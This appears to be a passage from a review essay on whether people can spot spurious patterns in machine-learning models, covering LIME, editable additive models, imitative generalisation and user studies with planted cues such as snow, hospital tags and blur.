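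Some spurious patterns look sensible. The pneumonia model had also learned that risk is lower when nobody has measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a possible sign of kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues explain that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. So the pattern depends on doctors' habits, as the asthma pattern does, and it would disappear in a hospital that ran the test on everyone. The researchers don't list this pattern among the terms that need repair.

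Other patterns are hard to judge even for people who know the field. The predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might come from retirement, which changes people's activity and their health insurance. The second might come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or from chance in the sample. Caruana and colleagues say that their models are still based on correlation, and that people can use a graph to find such questions but need more data to answer them.

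Experts also don't always improve a model by replacing its patterns with their own. For the original project, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges they considered meaningful, such as ages 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The curves learned from the raw numbers contained real detail that the experts' ranges left out. This fits a modest version of the view, in which people correct only the patterns they have reason to distrust.

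A model can also have too many terms for a person to check one by one. The model for returning patients had more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, or showing a doctor only those that matter most for one patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top term was a total of 40 hospital stays. However, a pattern that endangers a small group of patients may rank low if importance is measured by the effect on overall accuracy. The researchers recommend combining several measures, including the largest effect a term can have on any patient, which would help people find such patterns.

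Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program called GAM Changer that lets doctors edit such curves on screen without writing code. One physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had trained on records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. The physician discussed the graphs with three other researchers and made several changes:

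- The predicted risk had a peak at a body temperature of about 96°F. A low temperature can be a sign of sepsis, but there is no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line.
- The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked, so that treatment for sepsis came too late for the model to count it. The dip could make sick children look healthier than they were, and the physician flattened it.
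- Between 104 and 105.5°F there were many small dips, and the physician made the curve rise steadily instead.

The physician also kept an odd-looking pattern in which risk was lowest at about five breaths a minute below the supposed normal rate. This made sense because healthy adults breathe 12–15 times a minute, although the official range goes up to 20.

Only the second edit resembles the asthma case, where someone could trace the pattern to how hospitals treat patients. The physician removed the peak at 96°F because nothing known explained it, and defended smoothing the small dips by saying that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". Removing such patterns is reasonable when a missed case can kill a child. But lacking an explanation for a pattern is weaker evidence of an error than knowing its cause, since an unexplained peak could be noise or something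 real that doctors don't yet understand.

To guard against bad edits, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each change, for everyone or for a chosen group such as girls, and keeps a history so that users can undo any change. But it normally measures accuracy on examples from the same source as the training data, so one would expect a small drop even when an edit correctly repairs a spurious pattern. A doctor can still treat a sharp drop as a warning that an edit has damaged the model.

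### Explaining a text classifier with LIME

Text models often use thousands of words at once, and many of them represent words as lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. To see their patterns people need a post hoc explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME, which is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a small readable model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar inputs:

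1. Take the document and make thousands of copies, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, using only a few words.
5. Show the user those words and their weights.

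In step 4, the method looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_u \pi(u)\,\big(f(u) - g(u)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(u) = e^{-D(u)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $u$ is a copy, $f(u)$ is the opaque model's probability for it, $D(u)$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and the result is a heatmap.

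A blog post from the same year, also called *LIME*, describes a classifier that had to decide whether messages from internet discussion groups were about atheism or Christianity. The classifier gave one message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. In LIME's explanation, the words "Host" and "NNTP", which both come from the message's technical header, contributed 0.14 and 0.12 to this probability. When the blogger deleted them, the probability fell to about 0.31, as the explanation implied.

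Ribeiro and colleagues checked more systematically whether LIME finds the words a model uses. They applied it to readable models that used at most ten words for any one product review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them.

Greying out patches of an image won't reveal a rule such as calling every sepia photograph "retro", because no single patch is responsible. The greenish tint in Nagarajan and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs would be hard to find for the same reason. An explanation also applies only to examples close to the one it came from. In a review that calls a film "not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive rating, but a reader who expected the same in "not good" would be wrong.

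### The newsgroup experiments

The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection that researchers had used for years to compare text classifiers. The word "Posting", another part of the header, appears in 22% of the training messages from the two groups, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. The held-out messages have the same pattern. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of people who posted often.

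Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to measure how a classifier would do elsewhere. They trained one classifier on the original messages and another on the same messages after removing many of the words they expected not to generalise.

| Classifier | Held-out messages | Religion websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
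| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who compared the classifiers only on the held-out messages would have picked the first one, which did little better than guessing on the websites. The cleaning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the messages and raised it by 11.7 points on the websites. The cleaned classifier still did almost 20 points worse on the websites than on the messages. It may still have relied on other spurious cues, or the websites may be harder to classify.

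Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without any training in machine learning could pick the better classifier. They recruited crowd workers who knew the basics of religion and showed them both classifiers' explanations side by side, for six messages with up to six highlighted words each. The workers then chose the classifier they thought would do best in the real world. The experiment had four versions, which combined two ways of explaining a prediction with two ways of choosing the messages, and each version had 100 workers.

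The simpler explanation method deleted the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed. The simpler way of choosing messages was to pick them at random. The alternative picked messages whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible, so that workers didn't keep seeing the same word, such as "Posting". With both simpler methods, 68% of workers chose correctly, compared with 89% with LIME and messages picked for coverage. The other two combinations gave 75% and 80%. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the workers clearly learned something useful in all four.

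The workers saw the messages as well as the explanations, and no group saw the messages without highlighted words, so the experiment alone doesn't prove that the explanations were responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study that makes this more likely, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and did not notice its serious problems. The workers' results also varied with the method of explanation, which suggests that the explanations mattered.

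In another experiment, crowd workers repaired the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten messages with ten highlighted words each and marked the words to delete. It had three rounds:

1. Ten workers each marked words, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them, which gave ten new classifiers.
2. Five new workers examined each of these, which gave 50.
3. Five more examined each of the 50, which gave 250.

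On average, the classifiers became more accurate on the religion websites, although the workers had never seen the websites and didn't know they were part of the test. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes, so getting from the original classifier to a final one took just under 11 minutes of work. The workers also largely agreed on which words to delete. With the selected messages, they deleted about 200 words on the way to each final classifier, and 174 of those words were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

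This was close to the easiest possible case for human readers. The workers only had to judge whether a word was related to religion, and "Host" and "Posting" plainly aren't. Checking for relevance would not have caught the asthma rule, because asthma is highly relevant to pneumonia. To spot that error, a person had to know which patients go to intensive care, or at least be surprised enough by the rule to ask about it.

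Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a case like the underspecified models of D'Amour and colleagues. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user who distrusted every artificial word in the explanations picked the better classifier most reliably when shown LIME explanations of the selected examples.

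The experiment was designed so that validation accuracy could not help with this choice, so the explanations contained information that the score lacked. But the simulated user immediately recognised every artificial word, and the dispute is about how often real people recognise a cue.

### Choosing the hypothesis by human judgement

In the examples so far, people correct a model after it has learned. In 2020, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed that human judgement should instead help determine what a model learns. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it in 2021 under the name "imitative generalisation". The proposal is meant for a future in which models answer questions whose answers nobody can check.

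*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review of the idea, describes the problem in terms of priors. A prior is what a learner considers likely before it sees the data. A neural network has no explicit beliefs, but its design and training make it fit some rules more readily than others, which has the same effect. Christiano complains that networks have the wrong prior, since a rule that is easy for a network to fit may seem absurd to a person.

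Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is on snow, but in the new, unlabelled ones, some huskies are on grass. Two hypotheses fit the labelled photographs equally well: that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and that a husky is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. (In Ribeiro and colleagues' separate study of wolves and huskies, the wolves are on snow.)

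The people who help with the labelling don't know the breeds, so they can't simply correct the labels. But they know what sort of thing a breed is, and that it depends on the dog and not on the ground. Imitative generalisation tries to use this general knowledge in the following way:

1. Write down a candidate hypothesis $z$ in a form that people can read, such as a description of each breed.
2. Ask people how plausible $z$ is, before they consider the labelled photographs.
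3. Show people a labelled photograph together with $z$, and ask how likely the label would be if $z$ were true.
4. Train models to imitate both kinds of answer, since people can't judge millions of hypotheses and photographs themselves.
5. Search for the hypothesis with the best total score.
6. Give the winning hypothesis to people and have them label a random sample of the new photographs with its help.
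7. Train a model on those labels and let it label the rest of the new photographs.

The score in step 5 is the logarithm of the human prior plus the log likelihood of the labels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the labelled collection, $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is its label. Suppose people give the wolf-like description a probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in 100,000, and that under either one they would give each correct label a probability of 0.95. The sum over the photographs is then the same for both, so the wolf-like description ends up 1,000 times as probable as the white-pixel rule. People who apply it to a husky on grass label the photograph correctly.

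In the last step, the final model trains on a random sample of the new photographs and then labels others from the same source, so its held-out score on a random split is now a fair estimate of how well it reproduces the human answers. People have already handled the shift from snow to grass for the model.

The human prior is most useful when two rules fit the data equally well. If the white-pixel rule fits slightly better, giving each correct label a probability of 0.97, its advantage grows with every photograph and outweighs the prior's factor of 1,000 after about 330. The same problem arose with the cows and camels, where the ground was the better predictor in the collected data. A more detailed hypothesis might avoid this by adding that the huskies in this collection all happen to be on snow. People could then use the snow to judge the old photographs and ignore it in the new ones.

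### Objections to imitative generalisation

One objection is that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes agrees that people aren't necessarily good at it, but replies that nothing better is available. If people, with the help of AI systems, concluded that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. She adds that science mostly works by collecting data, which affects the likelihood. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists still need a prior to choose among them, and they prefer simple, elegant theories.

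The first part of this reply assumes that people can tell when the network's prior is better. The pneumonia project suggests they sometimes can't, since the experts' age ranges seemed sensible but were less accurate than the curves a model learned.

A related objection is that a realistic $z$ would contain a huge number of interdependent claims, and that nobody knows how to assign them a joint probability. Barnes answers that people would only need to judge whether a change makes the hypothesis more or less plausible. She is not sure how serious the problem is in practice.

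The more serious doubt is whether people could read $z$ at all. Even for dogs, explaining in words how to recognise a breed is probably harder than showing someone a few pictures. Barnes suggests adding diagrams, or using a neural network with a written note on what each part detects. The notes could be wrong, and a network whose snow detector was labelled "husky detector" would fit the old photographs just as well. But a person might notice that the supposed husky detector responds without any sign of ears, a tail or a fluffy coat, and give the annotated network a low prior.

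For harder tasks, $z$ would have to hold everything useful that an ordinary network could learn from the data, or developers would just use the ordinary network. Christiano at first imagined $z$ as a very large text that another model would break into pieces small enough for a person to read. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that he later came to expect that $z$ would have to look more like the structure of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that $z$ would probably end up being the network's weights. People would then have to understand a neural network before they could judge whether the network was plausible, which is the problem that a readable hypothesis was supposed to avoid.

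The proposal does have one advantage over asking a model to explain itself. If developers reward a model for correct predictions and for explanations that sound reasonable, the explanations need not match how the model makes its predictions. In imitative generalisation, people use $z$ to make the predictions, so a hypothesis that sounds good but doesn't help them predict the labels gets a low score.

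Barnes called imitative generalisation a research proposal, not yet an algorithm. She admitted the dog example is unrealistic, because in practice someone would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds. In a podcast interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, she said she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", only impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. Since then, no one appears to have published an experiment that runs the whole procedure, even on photographs of dogs.

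## Whether people notice a cue they were not told about

The case for showing people a model's patterns depends on their recognising a bad reason without being told to look for it. Researchers have tested this, with conflicting results, by planting a cue in the training data, training a model that relies on it, and checking what people conclude from the explanations.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

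In the best-known positive result, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if the bottom of the picture was snowy or light, and a husky otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and answered whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME heatmaps and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might use.

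| | Before the heatmaps | After the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the heatmaps, because no group of students answered twice without seeing them. Some students might have thought of snow anyway on a second look at the same pictures, particularly after being asked how the classifier worked. Almost half had already mentioned snow the first time, although they all had other guesses too.

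The students also had a clue that a developer might lack. One of the ten photographs showed a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and another showed a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. These two mistakes make it much easier to guess that the classifier was relying on snow. The 20 training photographs had no such exceptions, so a test set held out from them at random would have had none either. Even if 5% of photographs were exceptions, as with the cows and camels, a random draw of ten would include two or more only about 9% of the time.

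### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined why people could use explanations to find cues in some studies but struggled to in others. They noticed that in many of the successful cases, someone already knew or suspected the cue. As an example of an unknown cue, they describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

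They used three tasks: sorting children's hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each faulty model, they added a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They classed the initials and stripes as visible cues and the blur as non-visible.

A model doesn't necessarily learn a cue just because it is in the data, so the researchers measured each model's reliance on it. They took images without the cue that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. They call the result the spurious score:

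$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those that scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as normal. The researchers therefore knew which models an explanation should show to be faulty.

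The researchers tested three kinds of post hoc explanation. The heatmaps show how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The simplest version, the gradient, shows this directly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals when it traces the output back through the network.

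A concept test measures whether the model's score for a class depends on a feature that the user has defined. The method they used, TCAV, has three steps:

1. Collect images that have the feature, such as X-rays with a hospital tag.
2. Record the network's internal activity for those images and for others, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its weights give a direction $v$ that stands for "tag" inside the network.
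3. Measure how much the score for a class rises when the internal activity $h$ moves slightly in that direction, which is $\nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v$ for class $k$.

The user has to decide which features to test. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six areas a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints.

A training-example ranking orders the training images by their influence on one prediction. It estimates how much the error on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted for more:

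$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is the error on an image, and $H$ is the curvature of the training error around the trained weights. If the top-ranked training images for a tagged X-ray all have tags too, the model is probably using the tag. The calculation is difficult for a large network, so Adebayo and colleagues ran it on a linear model that approximated the network.

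They compared the explanations of faulty and normal models with three measures:

- The known-cue measure applies when the user knows the cue. It compares the faulty model's explanation of an image with the cue to the correct explanation, which marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure applies when the user doesn't know the cue and sees only images without it. It compares the explanations of a faulty model and a normal one for such images. A high value is bad, because nothing in the faulty model's explanations would make the user suspicious.
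- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue too.

For heatmaps, each measure is a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

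| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

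If the X-ray has a tag, the faulty model's heatmap marks it fairly well. The heatmaps show the blur poorly, even to someone who knows about it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag don't reveal that a model relies on it. The similarity scores support this well only for guided backpropagation, where the faulty model's heatmaps look a lot like the normal model's. With the other three methods, the two models' heatmaps are only weakly similar. But I doubt this difference would help the engineer, because she has no second model to compare hers with, and a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

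### False alarms

Heatmaps can also make a normal model look faulty. The researchers compared models' heatmaps of tagged images with a map that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity for the plain gradient was 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. Someone who used these heatmaps to check for reliance on the tag would have been at least as likely to blame the model that ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested watermarks and changes in lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is for the task.

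Concept tests were less prone to false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those cues, but missed the blur. When the researchers tested only the ordinary concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between faulty and normal models. They also tried generating concepts automatically, so that nobody would have to think of the tag, by cutting images into segments and treating each segment as a possible concept. This method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

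Training-example rankings also revealed a cue if the user chose a test image that contained it. However, one standard check on these rankings would have been misleading. It measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and a high share is supposed to be a good sign. The share rose in the faulty models, probably because all the training images with the cue came from one class.

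### Warned and unwarned participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 30 were machine-learning researchers. The team randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept tests, training-example rankings or just the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

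| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Unwarned participants did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Warned participants rejected it only when they had concept tests. Those who were warned but saw no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the normal one.

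The ratings allow a more hopeful reading. Unwarned people who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, while those with heatmaps or concept tests gave the normal model a 4 and the faulty one a 3. Some of the latter may have sensed that something was wrong, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

A rating is also an indirect measure of what someone noticed. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have noticed the cue and recommended the model anyway.

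### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this problem by not asking about trust. They reasoned that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers, including its errors. Each of their 1,150 participants, all crowd workers, saw one task with either one type of heatmap or no heatmap.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the model's answers for seven new images. Nobody saw heatmaps while predicting, since a heatmap might reveal the answer without helping people understand the model. One group studied fake heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking in the picture, regardless of the model. This control tests whether heatmaps help merely by making people more attentive.

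One of the three tasks repeated the wolves and huskies with a similar biased classifier. Another used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confuses. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly in the last round.

| What participants studied | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
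|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Fake heatmaps | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

With Grad-CAM, a widely used type of heatmap, participants correctly predicted about six of the seven answers for wolves and huskies, compared with four or five without heatmaps. Their best score was 85.7%, in the second round. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped on this task by a statistically significant margin. Participants did no better with fake heatmaps than without heatmaps, so the benefit did not come from closer attention alone.

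This study has a comparison group, which the original wolf-and-husky study lacked. Half of the wolf and husky images were chosen because the model misclassified them, so that participants could not do well just by recognising the animal. Participants saw far more exceptions than the two in ten shown to Ribeiro and colleagues' students. But those without heatmaps saw the same proportion of exceptions as those with them, and predicted only about 63% of the model's answers. Exceptions may be necessary for people to notice the cue, but the heatmaps clearly helped.

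The two studies that seem to disagree also gave participants different tasks. Colin and colleagues' participants had to work out the model's rule but not judge whether it was a bad one. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to recommend the model, without first requiring them to work out its rule.

### Where the model looks and what it uses there

No heatmap method gave a significant benefit on the fox images. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image the model relies on, but not which feature of that part it uses. If the heatmap marks a fox's ears, the model might be responding to their size, their shape or the colour of the fur. Someone who doesn't know which of these the model uses can't predict its answer for the next fox.

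They tested this idea by measuring how alike the marked regions of the two classes looked. The regions were very similar for the foxes, whichever method had marked them, and across the three tasks heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. The researchers also considered whether heatmaps fail because they don't match what the model does or because they are too complicated to read, but neither explained the failure on the foxes. With only three tasks, though, some other difference between them could be responsible. Fel, one of the researchers, similarly writes in a later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that heatmaps are enough to find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

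This is why snow is a favourable example. It fills its own part of the picture, so once a heatmap marks that part, the model could be using only one obvious thing. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is similar. But suppose a pneumonia model relies on how sharp or bright the lungs look, which may depend on the machine. Its heatmap would mark the lungs, the area a doctor would want it to use. That would be worse than having no heatmap, because it would reassure the doctor about a model that relies on a shortcut.

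### Explanations that show what the model uses

The evidence so far is mixed on whether explanations that show which features a model uses work better than heatmaps, which show only which parts of the input it relies on. They should work better if that limitation is why heatmaps fail.

Sixt and colleagues invented two species of block animals, Peekies and Stretchies, that differ in the position of their legs. When the leg position was ambiguous, the animal's colour helped to predict its species, so a model could improve its predictions by using colour as well. To check that their model did use colour, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing the colour flipped 7.1% of the model's predictions, mostly in a consistent direction, while changing the background flipped 2.6% in no particular direction.

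They then asked 240 people which attributes mattered to the model. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, each illustrated with example images. Another saw counterfactuals, versions of an image altered to change the model's answer. A third saw only 50 images sorted by how confident the model was in each species, with no explanation.

The sorted images worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people judge some attributes more accurately. Explanations therefore have to help people more than a simple, well-organised set of the model's answers does. The task wasn't trivial with the sorted images, since people in an earlier test with 50 participants had struggled to find both planted biases with them. The participants in this study also had a list of attributes to rate, which gave them a hint about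 what to look for.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people object to a cue in plain view. Their 59 participants judged a simulated AI system that decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the researchers showed five other images that the system supposedly treated as similar. The system was using the background if all five images had the same background as the original, and ignoring it if the backgrounds varied. An instruction video had explained that too much similarity raises doubts about whether a system will work on other images.

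Participants then rated the system from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60.1 when the five images matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks, and 48.5 when the distance varied. This makes sense because the danger depends on distance. The average was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a significant difference. Of the 59 people, 40 rated the system about the same either way, 14 preferred a repeated background, and 5 preferred a varied one.

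When the images got the person's distance and direction wrong but the action right, participants liked the system more if the background stayed the same, which is close to rewarding a shortcut. Müller's earlier *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) found that people prefer explanations that closely match the original image and don't distinguish sensible generalisations from mistakes.

It isn't clear whether the participants failed to notice the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have considered whether each feature mattered for danger, which is an easier question than what the system had learned, and ignored the background because it didn't matter. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and the system was simulated. But a real cue, such as sunny weather in all the images, would often be harder to spot than an identical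 background.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) put the cue in writing. Their model uses only race and gender to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

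Each of 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of each candidate's scores and descriptions of similar candidates. Nobody worked out the full rule, and only three people got part of it. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a possible problem with race or gender, and this was less common in the other two groups. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others.

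This result shows that accurate but irrelevant information can make a cue harder to notice. A developer might add the same kind of charts with good intentions. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out how much each feature mattered to the model, so the result is not evidence that people would miss the rule if they could read it.

People do much better when they know what kind of cue to look for and the explanation names it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark the concepts that seemed spurious in concept bottleneck models, which score an image for understandable concepts and then predict the label from those scores. In one type of model, the concepts were words, such as "beach", "forest" and "hooked seabird beak" for Waterbirds. In the other type, people saw typical image patches instead.

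The researchers then retrained the models to rely less on the marked concepts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9% with the word concepts and from 71.9% to 79.4% with the image patches. The first figure varied a lot between sessions. When a language model instead of a person marked the words, worst-group accuracy reached 58.3%, so the judgement can't have been very difficult. No group looked at the concepts without being told to find spurious ones.

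### Cues that people cannot see

People cannot perceive some cues, however closely they look. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images such as chest X-rays, often when clinical experts cannot. If race is linked to a diagnosis in the collected data, a network could use it as a shortcut, and a doctor who looked at a heatmap of the image regions it relied on would see only ordinary anatomy.

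Networks can recognise race, but a network trained for diagnosis may not use it. It is also unclear which cues networks use to recognise race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that estimated patients' age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics known to differ between racial groups in large populations. In heart ultrasound, the hidden cue may therefore be a mixture of more ordinary ones.

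Hidden cues also occur outside images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. This is a problem even for readable models, because a doctor can find the curve for each vital sign medically sensible but have no way to see that the values together also reveal the patient's race.

A cue can also be too spread out for a heatmap to help. Zech and colleagues, for example, found signs of the hospital system in most regions of an X-ray. Measurement works better than visual inspection for such cues. A developer can compare a model's accuracy across racial groups, or blur images and count how often the answer changes. But the developer must already suspect a cue to choose either check, and people who weren't warned about it don't.

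### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the warning, the visibility of the cue and the choice of examples, and none of them varied these separately. Still, these differences can probably explain most of the disagreement.

Only Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned people to be warned or not, and in their study the warning made a clear difference only when combined with concept tests. A general warning, like the one in Müller and Klausing's video, seems too vague. But the task itself can act as a warning. The students who looked at wolves and huskies had to say how the classifier told them apart. The crowd workers in the newsgroups experiment had to choose between two classifiers, so they could guess that one had a problem. A person who has to approve a single model may only check whether its answers look right, and a model that relies on a shortcut gets most answers right on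 the collected data.

To notice a cue they were not told about, people have to be able to perceive it and separate it from everything else in the same place. They can't perceive race in an X-ray or, probably, a subtle blur. They can do both with snow, hospital tags and words such as "Posting".

The choice of examples may be the easiest difference to overlook. A heatmap or a training-example ranking can reveal a tag only if the user looks at an image that has one. If a share $c$ of the images contain the cue and the user looks at $k$ random images, the chance of seeing it at least once is

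$$1 - (1 - c)^k$$

If a cue appears in half of the images, a sample of ten will almost certainly include it. If it appears in 1% of images, a sample of ten will include it only about 10% of the time, and the user would need to look at about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Seeing the cue once might not be enough to make the user suspicious, either. Snow was in about half of the ten photographs that the students saw, and in two of the ten, the background and the animal suggested different answers.

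Readable models avoid this last problem. A rule about asthma names the condition and is on the list whether or not the doctor looks at a patient who has it. Adebayo and colleagues tested only post hoc explanations of image networks, so their negative result applies less directly to a model whose terms a person can read one by one. It still applies if the cue doesn't appear as a term, or if the person doesn't know enough to find the term suspicious.

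## Whether people judge patterns correctly and act on what they see

Someone who spots a pattern in a model still has to judge whether the pattern will fail and, if so, stop relying on it. Knowing the subject well is not always enough to judge this correctly, because a pattern can hold in patients' records without being true of the patients themselves.

### How the data arose

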